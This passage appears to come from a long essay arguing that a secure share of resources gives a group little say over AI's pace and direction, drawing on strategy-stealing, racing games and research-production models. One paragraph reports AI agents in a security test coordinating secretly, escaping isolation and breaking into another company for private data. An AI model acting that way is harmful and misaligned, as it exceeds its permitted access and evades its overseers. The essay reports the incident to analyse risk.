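# Why a secure share of resources does not give a group control over the pace and direction of technology

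## What does a group keep when it keeps its share?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to build and govern AI systems so that they do not cause great harm. Part of the field studies who will hold money, computers and political influence once AI systems can run companies, do research and advise governments. Writers on this question usually measure a group's position by its *share*, the fraction of the world's resources and influence it holds. The group may be a country, a company, a political movement, or humanity as a whole, as opposed to AI systems with goals of their own.

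It makes sense for a group to want to protect its share, but a country might hold a tenth of the world's wealth and computing power for fifty years and have almost no say over how fast AI improves. The *frontier* is the capability of the most advanced systems anyone has built at a given time, and everyone lives with the same frontier, whatever they own. *Pace* is how fast the frontier advances. *Direction* is which technologies people develop, out of all those they could, and in what order.

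### Copying a rival's strategy

The best-known argument that people could keep their share comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. An AI system is *unaligned* if it pursues goals that people do not share. Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent, and asks whether humans can expect to end up with 99 percent of the future. They can if they divide into 99 groups and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that they have the means to do this: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long run, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains about as much. (The name comes from the theory of board games, where one can sometimes prove that the second player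 has no winning plan by showing that the first player could use it too.)

Copying gives the humans *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power, such as money, computing power or political standing, that they can use for many different ends. The flexibility matters because an AI with one fixed goal could start planning for it today, while people do not yet know what they will want in a thousand years. If the early moves are much the same whatever the goal, people lose little by gathering general-purpose resources now and deciding later how to use them.

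The example of the 99 groups rests on a proof by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's model, *n* players each choose an action, and the rules then give each player a nonnegative fraction of a prize, with the fractions adding up to 1. The outcome may also depend on a fact nobody knows beforehand, such as where the richest ore lies. The game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap winnings. Taylor proves that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

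For a coalition of 99 among 100 players, the proof splits the coalition into 99 groups of one player each, the same size as the rival. Each group picks its action at random, independently of the others, using the same probabilities as the rival. By symmetry, each group then has the same expected share as the rival. These 100 equal shares must add up to 1, so each is 1/100, and the coalition's expected share is 99/100.

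The guaranteed share rises in steps as a coalition grows, and a coalition with 60 percent of the players can count on only half the prize if the other 40 percent act as one. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games even coalitions of nearly two-thirds can get no more than half. Minorities can count on almost nothing. Taylor describes a game in which everyone picks a number and the prize goes to those who picked the most popular one. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number between 1 and 1,000, the outsiders get, on average, at most a thousandth of the prize. The coalition also has to know its rival's strategy before it can copy it. Taylor regards this as a major problem, since the best way to gain resources in the real world depends on one's position, and it is unclear what copying a move means for someone in a different position.

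The proof also depends on a prize of constant size. Symmetry shows only that each group does as well as its rival. To conclude that a group gets 99 percent of the original prize, we also need every gain for one side to be an equal loss for the other. Suppose instead that a hundred equal groups are building AI, and one finds a fast method that carries a 1 percent chance of ruining the world. If the other 99 copy it and the risks are independent, every group keeps its 1 percent share, but the chance that the world survives falls to 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the 99 refuse, the world has a 99 percent chance of surviving, but the reckless group pulls ahead.

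### Keeping influence and still losing

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several come from differences between goals. It is easier to build an AI or institution that serves a goal whose success anyone can check, and easier to unite people around a simple goal than a complicated one. Others come from human weakness. People need to stay alive and sane while in contact with the rest of the world, so an unaligned AI can threaten them with weapons or manipulation that work less well against the AI. Two more arise because the total value available can shrink. A party willing to destroy value can use that threat in bargaining, and a small group has less reason than a large one to avoid risks that fall on everybody. Another is that people want many things besides long-run influence. In the comments below the post, Christiano added a worry that people will hand resources to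 an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Nearly everything on this list is a way for a group to lose its share or for the total to shrink. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and was among the post's most persistent critics, raised a different problem. Dai argued that the case for copying depends on people being able to make the assumption true without too much difficulty, and on their getting most of what they really want if it is true. Dai thought that people in the debate, Dai included, kept switching between "we will capture similar influence" and "things will turn out all right". Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as something to suppose for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal of making it true needed a better name.

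Dai's short post *(Logical) Time is of the essence* gives a fairly exotic example of how the second claim can fail. Some theorists think that agents who can never communicate might still bargain, each by working out what the other would do, and that an agent can lose such a bargain by thinking too much before it commits itself. The risk depends on how much computation the agent has done, regardless of how much calendar time has passed. A group that uses huge amounts of computation in a race for resources, and leaves its big decisions until the race is over, may therefore make them too late. One reply to Dai was that only some kinds of thinking create this risk. Research into better cooling for computer hardware teaches an AI nothing about distant bargaining partners, so a group could wait if it avoids learning the wrong things. It might even replace its competitive AI afterwards with a naive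 one that has learned nothing from the contest.

The simpler version of the objection, that some choices have deadlines, is hard to dispute even for the many people who don't take bargaining of that kind seriously. If a town keeps all its savings until after the river floods, it is too late to spend them on a levee that could have prevented the flood. Flexible influence is valuable because it lets people decide later, and it loses that value when events settle the matter first.

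### What has one value for everyone

Money, land and compute (the computing power used to train, run and improve AI systems) can be divided. One group can own a quarter of them, another a tenth, and each can use its part without asking the rest. But there is only one technological frontier, so a group can't slow the frontier's advance for its own share alone. The pace of that advance is a *collective variable*, a quantity that has one value for everyone and that many groups' actions produce together. Direction is another, and technical standards very often are too, since a network works only if its machines follow the same protocol.

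Suppose that in two worlds, five groups hold 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent of all wealth, land and compute, and these shares never change. In the first world, AI takes nine years to become able to do any office job. In the second, it advances three times as fast and takes three years. The group with 25 percent needs six years to retrain its workers, rewrite its laws and learn how to test such systems for safety, so it finishes three years early in the first world and three years late in the second. It may well be richer in the second world, and it can spend some of that money on preparing faster. But every group's share is the same in both worlds throughout, so the shares cannot be why this group is ready in one world and not in the other.

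The example shows only that constant shares are compatible with very different paces. Whether real groups lack control over the pace depends on how the pace comes about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes humanity from an organised group because humanity has no seat of authority and no explicit objectives. Its "goals" emerge from billions of people and countless institutions acting on one another through markets and culture. A group with a quarter of the world's wealth can act with that wealth, but there is no board on which it gives the group a quarter of the votes.

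Public opinion offers a rough parallel. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press on a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. About eight in ten wanted their government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Ortutay and Sanders add that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump resisted one for fear that China would gain an advantage. This is weak evidence about shares, because having an opinion is different from holding resources, and people can tell a pollster that things are moving too fast without giving anything up. Still, if preferences affected the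 pace in proportion to the number of people who have them, one would expect a majority that large to have a visible effect.

A related idea is *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because the systems cannot run without human work. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. They think this could happen even if every AI follows its instructions. They also distinguish absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but play a dwindling part in economic decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*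 (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people lose influence and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment say too little about the social side of the process, which they were meant to add to more technical accounts of AI risk. Relative disempowerment is a *falling* share, but the puzzle about pace and direction remains even for a group whose share does not fall.

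### The argument in premises

The claim that a secure share leaves pace and direction unsecured can be laid out in four steps.

1. Each group keeps its share of wealth, compute and other flexible influence.
2. Some outcomes that groups care about have one value for everyone, among them the pace of AI, the direction of technology and many technical standards.
3. The rules that turn many groups' actions into those outcomes do not weight each group by its share.
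4. So a group that keeps its share does not thereby secure the pace, direction or standards it wants.

The first premise, that a group keeps its share, is an assumption made for the sake of argument. Taylor's theorem does not establish it for minorities, Christiano lists eleven reasons for doubt, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. If the premise is false, the group has a worse problem than the one discussed here, because it could lose the share itself. Assuming the premise is true lets us ask what a share is good for when nobody takes it away.

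The second premise is nearly true by definition, though it can be disputed in marginal cases. A religious community may choose its own speed of adoption by refusing to use AI, but it cannot choose how capable its neighbours' systems are, or how those systems affect the price of its goods and the safety of its borders. How much a group can insulate itself varies a lot from one technology to another.

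The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is an empirical claim. Under a proportional rule, the pace would be roughly the average of the speeds that different groups want, weighted by their resources. A group that held a quarter of all resources and wanted a full stop would then cut the pace by a quarter, so its share would give it a fair measure of control even though it did not get its way. Under other rules, the same group might change nothing if the fastest developer sets the pace, or might stop everyone if every developer needs something that only this group can supply.

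## How does the pace of a technology depend on each group's effort?

A rule that gives each group a say in proportion to its resources is only one way to combine many efforts into a single result. Economists have compared such rules for public goods, which are things like clean air that everyone enjoys once they exist and that one person's use does not diminish. They usually assumed that separate contributions add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that two other rules are just as important in practice.

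### The sum, the best effort and the weakest link

Suppose the five groups from the earlier example, with 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent of all resources, each put everything they have into a common project. If efforts add up, the result is 100. If only the best effort counts, the result is 40, and if the smallest effort limits the result, it is 5. If the group with 20 percent then drops out, the first result falls to 80, the second stays at 40, and the third falls to zero. The same share gives this group proportionate influence in the first case, no influence in the second, and the power to stop the project in the third.

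Hirshleifer expected the weakest-link rule to apply where each person is responsible for one link of a chain. His best-shot rule tends to apply when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might win it. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorted the problems that countries share along similar lines, and Anomaly (2009) gives examples in a review of the book. A single country could build a missile system to divert an asteroid, which would protect everyone else. The world gets rid of polio only if every country does. Slowing climate change depends on the combined efforts of many countries, but it doesn't require Monaco or Montenegro, which emit too little to matter.

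### Which rule fits AI?

The frontier depends on the best effort almost by definition, since only the most advanced systems count towards it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms this way. Each firm chooses a development speed between zero and one at every moment, its capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities.

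In a model like this, a firm that is behind can stop without changing the frontier. If the firm in front stops, the frontier stands still until the other firm catches up. A leader's *lead* is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, so a leader with a six-month lead can hold the frontier still for at most about six months. After that, the follower moves the frontier forward. If the follower goes as fast as the old leader would have gone, every later advance arrives six months late, even if the old leader never starts again.

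The same arithmetic makes a worldwide halt a weakest-link task. If five equally advanced developers could each improve their systems by 10 units a year, and each chooses how much to slow down, the frontier moves at 10 minus the smallest slowdown. If four of them stop completely and one continues at full speed, the frontier still moves at 10. A halt would need fewer countries to take part than polio eradication does, since a country with little compute could not push the frontier forward anyway.

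Hirshleifer's theory looks encouraging here, because people have less reason to shirk when the worst contribution decides the result. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) supported this, with free riding lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. But the theory and experiments concern a good that everyone in the group wants. A developer that keeps going while others halt may gain from their restraint, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

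When one laboratory publishes a training method, every other laboratory can use it, including the leader. The leader's progress then depends partly on everyone's research, and the groups' contributions add up. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a study of how records advance, offers some evidence that access to others' work matters. It compares phases in which participants could see the best current solution in real time with phases in which solutions stayed hidden. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many record-setting advances over the same interval. This result doesn't measure how much AI companies learn from each other's work, much of which they keep secret. If a group that is not in the lead withdraws, the frontier slows only if the leader uses that group's ideas.

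### The research equation

Economists often describe the adding-up of research effort with an equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

new ideas per year = constant × effort^λ × existing knowledge^φ

The constant converts units of effort into units of ideas. Effort can mean researchers, money or compute for experiments, and the choice affects the results substantially. Existing knowledge is the stock of ideas so far. Researchers have to infer it from something measurable, such as how much computation a program needs to do a given job.

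The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, earlier ideas make later ones easier to find. If φ is negative, new ideas get harder to find because people found the easy ones first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covering the whole economy from 1930 to 2015, that corresponds to a φ of about −2.1. At that value, each doubling of knowledge cuts the number of new ideas from a given effort by more than three quarters. Bloom's team had to assume that λ equals 1 to get this number.

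The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the rate of new ideas rises when more people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the rate when λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent when λ is 0.5. Economists call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same name for it in a similar equation for AI progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the effect: extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and the most valuable research may be hard to split into parallel pieces.

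Suppose five laboratories are looking for the same breakthrough. Each would take ten years on average alone, with success equally likely at any time. If their attempts are independent, the five together take two years on average, and four take two and a half. Losing one of the five therefore cuts the pace by a fifth, as it would with λ at 1, even though only the first success counts. If all five duplicate the same experiments, losing one does not slow the pace, which corresponds to a λ of 0. Real research falls between these extremes.

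### How large is λ?

Most estimates are well below 1. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured effort by labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.85.

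The range is this wide because effort and knowledge have usually grown together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of more knowledge. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.97 between the number of researchers and productivity in American data from 1948 to 2014. They estimate that these 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on λ as three independent ones would. They could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

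Erdil and colleagues got a much clearer result for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its contributors record how many tests they run each day, and one can work out how much less computation each new version needs to play equally well. From these data, the researchers estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. Stockfish is closer to AI research than the productivity of a whole economy is, but it is only one program. The researchers also warn that people may put in more effort when a field looks promising, which would distort the estimate. For computer vision, where they had much less data, their 90 percent range for λ was 0.29 to 6.0, which is so wide that it is nearly useless.

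Modelers of AI progress therefore choose a value for the exponent. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, sets the exponent on software research spending at 0.14. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes 0.5 for research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. I would not put much weight on any single number, but a value below 1 is a safer assumption than 1.

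### When one group withdraws

If a group that does a fraction *s* of all research stops, a fraction 1 − *s* of the effort remains, and the pace falls to (1 − *s*)^λ of what it was. The exponent φ does not affect this ratio, because the stock of knowledge is the same in both cases. The last column of the table shows how long an advance that would otherwise have taken ten years would take if the remaining effort stays constant.

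| λ | Fall in pace if 20% of effort stops | Fall in pace if 50% of effort stops | Time for a ten-year advance if 20% stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 12.5 years |
| 0.5 | 11% | 29% | 11.2 years |
| 0.39 (Stockfish) | 8% | 24% | 10.9 years |
| 0.2 (average estimate) | 4% | 13% | 10.5 years |

A group's effect on the pace matches its share of the effort only in the top row. These figures are for the case where all ideas spread freely. Where some don't, a group behind the leader has less effect than the table shows.

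Growth in effort makes the delay smaller still. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and notes that a laboratory starting a year late could repeat the original research path with an eighth of its compute, rather than the half it would have needed a year earlier. The same reasoning applies when a group withdraws. If a fifth of all research compute drops out, the rest has to grow by 25 percent to reach the old total, which takes just under two months at Gan's growth rate. From then on, the remaining groups follow the old schedule about two months behind. Even if half of all research compute dropped out for good, the delay would never exceed six months, whatever the value of λ. This assumes the remaining compute keeps growing at the old rate, which is less certain if the group that left was paying for a good part of the new chip factories.

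### What the simple cases leave out

A follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this by splitting the follower's speed into two parts. One part is its own research, at a speed *a*. The other is learning from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction δ (delta) of the remaining gap *G* each month. When the leader halts, the follower gains on it at *a* + δ*G*, and since *G* is shrinking, so is the follower's speed. It catches up after

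ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

and *G* is the gap at the moment of the halt. The ratio *u* compares learning with the follower's own research at that moment.

Suppose learning from the leader provides 80 percent of the follower's speed when the leader halts, and this contribution shrinks in proportion to the gap. The follower slows to 60 percent of its original speed once it has closed half the gap, and to 20 percent as it draws level. A gap that would have taken six months to close at the original speed takes about twelve. So the "six months" in the simple case depends on how one measures the lead. People often measure it by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and by that measure a leader with a six-month lead could hold the frontier still for a year.

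Gan's calculation takes the six and twelve months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which put the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The 80 percent is the value that makes those two estimates consistent, and nobody has measured it directly. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody left to learn from. In Gan's fuller version of the model, its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the old leader's full speed, so the frontier would start moving again very slowly.

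Test scores give only weak support for the idea that followers learn from leaders. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares how far AI developers trailed their best rival in each kind of task with how much their next models improved there. A gap one point larger went with about half a point more improvement. Developers caught up mainly where they were weak, and less where a rival was unusually strong. The catching up could come from copying, but work on their own weak spots would produce much the same pattern.

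Other reactions make a withdrawal less effective. If a fifth of all effort stops, the remaining groups can cancel the loss by raising their own effort by 25 percent, though whether they want to depends on their incentives. Some of that increase may come from the withdrawn resources, because researchers who lose their jobs can join a rival, investors can move their money, and chips that one company does not buy are available to another. If half of the withdrawn effort moves to competitors, a 20 percent withdrawal reduces total effort by only 10 percent, and with λ at 0.5 the pace falls by 5 percent instead of 11.

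The equation also treats all units of effort as interchangeable. A group with a fifth of the money might employ the people who have most of the best ideas, and its departure would then slow progress more than the table indicates. The group might instead be repeating what others have already done, and its departure would then matter less.

### Slowing one's own adoption

A group that cannot slow the frontier can still decide how quickly to adopt new technology. Without anyone else's agreement, a country can require human teachers in its schools, refuse to license AI doctors, or keep AI out of its courts. People who care mostly about who judges them in court or how their children learn may get most of what they want from such choices.

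Adoption has some effect on the frontier because customers help pay for research. If a region that buys 20 percent of all AI services stopped buying them, and research budgets fell in proportion, the pace would fall by the amounts in the table. But Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest systems internally first. A country's rules about its own schools and hospitals also do not apply to a laboratory abroad that uses AI to build better AI.

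Frontier technology also affects people who have not adopted it. Chan and colleagues list biological and cyber attacks, labour market disruption and loss of control over AI systems among the risks that faster progress would bring forward. An attacker with a frontier system can target people who have never used one. A country's licensing rules can protect its doctors' jobs, but its exporters still have to compete with foreign firms that use AI. A rival state might also turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, leaving a country that chose to adopt slowly weaker than before, even though its wealth and territory have not changed.

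Chan and colleagues describe an incident that shows how little a victim's own choices can matter. OpenAI was running about 1,200 of its internal AI agents on cybersecurity tests, and each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran those agents.

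In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the chance of disaster depends on how far the frontier is ahead of the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. A firm that paused long ago faces the same risk as the firm that is racing, and in the meantime its profit shrinks as its rival improves.

Slow adoption can even add to the danger in some fields. Chan and colleagues think that in cybersecurity, attack and defence could both speed up with AI and keep pace with each other, but that holds only for defenders who use AI. Defence is harder for everyone in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and injected into each person. A country that has kept AI out of its laboratories and hospitals would face the same virus, and would probably have to wait for other countries to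 supply the vaccine.

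## Why do groups that would rather slow down keep racing?

A developer that fears a fast pace gains little by stopping alone, so developers who share that fear have reason to stop together. Some of their leaders say they would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

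By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Since then, their employers have kept releasing more capable systems.

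Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations, and they lead to different advice.

### Two dilemmas

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to describe how supporters of racing see the contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

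| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each side would gain by breaking it.

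In a *trust dilemma*, each side wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real contest looks more like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (5 rather than 3), but if B races, A still does better by racing (1 rather than 0). Both sides holding back and both sides racing are *equilibria*, outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. If the numbers measured exactly how much A values each outcome, A would hold back whenever it thought B was more than one-third likely to do so. Two sides that both want restraint can therefore end up racing because each doubts that the other will hold back.

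Hassabis's answer fits the trust dilemma if we take it literally. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say the same thing, since it gains when its rivals stop. We therefore can't tell from public statements which game the companies are playing.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a ceiling μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad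 as a disaster.

When the ceiling μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas when μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A race with more teams is usually more dangerous. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. When there are more teams, each expects to win less often, so it gains less from being careful, but the advantage of being slightly faster does not shrink in the same way.

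More surprisingly, information about capabilities can lead teams to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak can make up for it only by cutting safety, and a strong team cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' has neither reason. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, supports the point about weak teams.

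Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10, the risk is about 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Less enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model.

These teams choose once, at the same time, and have no option to stop. Because they can't respond to one another, they can't slow down together in the most obvious way, where one team slows and another sees this and slows too.

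### Two firms and a moving safety level

The two-firm model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* allows for that kind of response. The safety level is the capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 (a standstill) and 1 (the firms' top speed). The *hazard*, the chance of disaster per period, is zero while the frontier is at or below the safety level. Above it, the hazard rises or stays the same as the gap grows. Systems already above the safety level keep creating risk even while both firms pause.

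Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α (alpha), and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by a smaller amount, β (beta). If both firms advance by one unit, each earns α − β more.

*Pacing* means developing AI below the greatest possible speed so that safety work can keep up. Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety level. If they pace, they advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) per period, and they run no risk. If they race, their profits grow at the full α − β, but they face a hazard that may rise as they leave safety behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it by the *effective hazard* *h*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much. With a discount rate *r*, which measures how much less the firms value later profits, each unit of today's profit is worth in total

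- 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace
- 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + *h*) if both race

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). If safety advances at half of top speed (*g* = 0.5) and α − β is 0.1, the cutoff is 5 percent per period. Racing then adds five percentage points to the growth of profits, and a 5 percent chance per period of losing everything cancels that gain.

A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, comes from the choice of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The leader can slow to the speed of safety research, and nobody is at risk until the rival draws level. Slowing costs the leader (1 − *g*)α of profit growth per period and does not reduce the harm it suffers from the rival's progress. When both firms slow down, each also suffers less harm from the other's progress, so a smaller hazard is enough to make slowing worthwhile.

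With α at 0.2, β at 0.1 and *r* at 0.15, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent, and the model gives these results:

| Effective hazard per period | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 6% | 10 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Only pacing |

Firms are more likely to pace themselves when safety progress is faster, when they are more patient, and when the technology is more dangerous.

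The table assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, but real developers disagree widely about the risk. A firm that believed the hazard was 2 percent would expect to gain by racing whatever its rival did, so one such firm could be enough to prevent pacing.

### Racing when both would gain from pacing

At a hazard of 8 percent, each firm would be about 30 percent better off if both slowed down, yet they can keep racing forever. Neither can get the better outcome by slowing down alone, because the result also depends on how the other responds.

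Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is at the safety level, the follower is slightly behind, and the hazard is between the two cutoffs. If the follower will race regardless, slowing down gives the leader only a short period of safety before the follower catches up and the race resumes without the leader's head start. Slowing is then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit, and racing at once is worth 0.3448. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but the leader races because of it. If the follower would pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

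Two firms that start level can keep each other pacing if each threatens to race from then on should the other ever speed up. In this middle range of hazards, the threat works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. It fails if safety research is already far behind the frontier. Waiting for the research to catch up would then mean a long time without growth while the danger remained, so the leader prefers to race even against a rival that is willing to pace.

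In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never restart. They first suppose that each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses profits to its rival, whose progress could still cause the disaster. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until the disaster, which is certain to happen.

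They then add the fear that the rival is a fanatic that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms rarely race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that will learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for that instead of stopping first. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and even faster news restores it.

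### Hidden capabilities

An AI company's rivals cannot see the systems it uses only internally. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay *L* between building a system and deploying it. If firms agree to pace but one secretly races, it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* by the time its rival notices, and it keeps that lead for as long as the race continues.

With the numbers in the last table and a delay of two periods, the cheater gains a lead of one unit of capability and earns about 10 percent more profit than it would have in an even race. Whether that is worth the added danger depends on the hazard. Assuming the hazard is constant above the safety level, pacing survives delays of up to about 2.1 periods when the hazard is 6 percent, and up to about 8.2 periods when it is 8 percent. Pacing survives no delay when the hazard is exactly 5 percent, and any delay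 when it is above the second cutoff.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that, however briefly work stays hidden, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race, even at hazards where pacing would be much better for both. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company.

This is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' earlier finding that ignorance is safer, but the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In the older model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and cannot make agreements. In the newer one, firms learn whether their rivals are keeping to a pace that both prefer, and can respond if they aren't.

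### The side that fears disaster less

The two firms in these models have the same stake in avoiding disaster. Wei Dai, the critic of the strategy-stealing assumption, devised a three-move game to show what happens when the stakes differ.

In a game between two players, A and B, at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and ruin for both at 0. B also values its own victory at 3, but values both A's victory and shared ruin at 0. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and ruins both players otherwise. Surrendering hands the victory to B. If A passes, B has the same three options on the same terms. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

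The way to solve such a game is to start from the end:

1. If A has passed, B gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing too, and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing. Surrender is worth nothing to B. So B will press.
2. A can foresee this. If A passes, B presses, and A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If A presses, it gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If A surrenders, it gets 2.

So A surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button. If both players had been certain to pass, A's expected payoff would have been 2.5 and B's 1.5. Both have the same button with the same odds, so A could copy B's move exactly. But copying would give A a lower expected payoff than surrendering, because ruin is worse for A than losing. Taylor's proof doesn't cover this game because the players' total payoff varies with the outcome. It is 5 if B wins, 3 if A wins and 0 if both are ruined.

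Commenters replied that if people had fully solved alignment, the remaining competition for long-run resources would be close to a contest for a prize of fixed size. Dai doubted this and offered another example. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by spending what they own. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. In equilibrium, both spend half of their holdings and split the new galaxy evenly, so each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of the 1 it would have had if they had agreed to divide it. Their shares stay equal throughout. Others thought that a real race into space would use only a small fraction of the available resources, because fast probes need few resources.

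### Does self-interest favour restraint?

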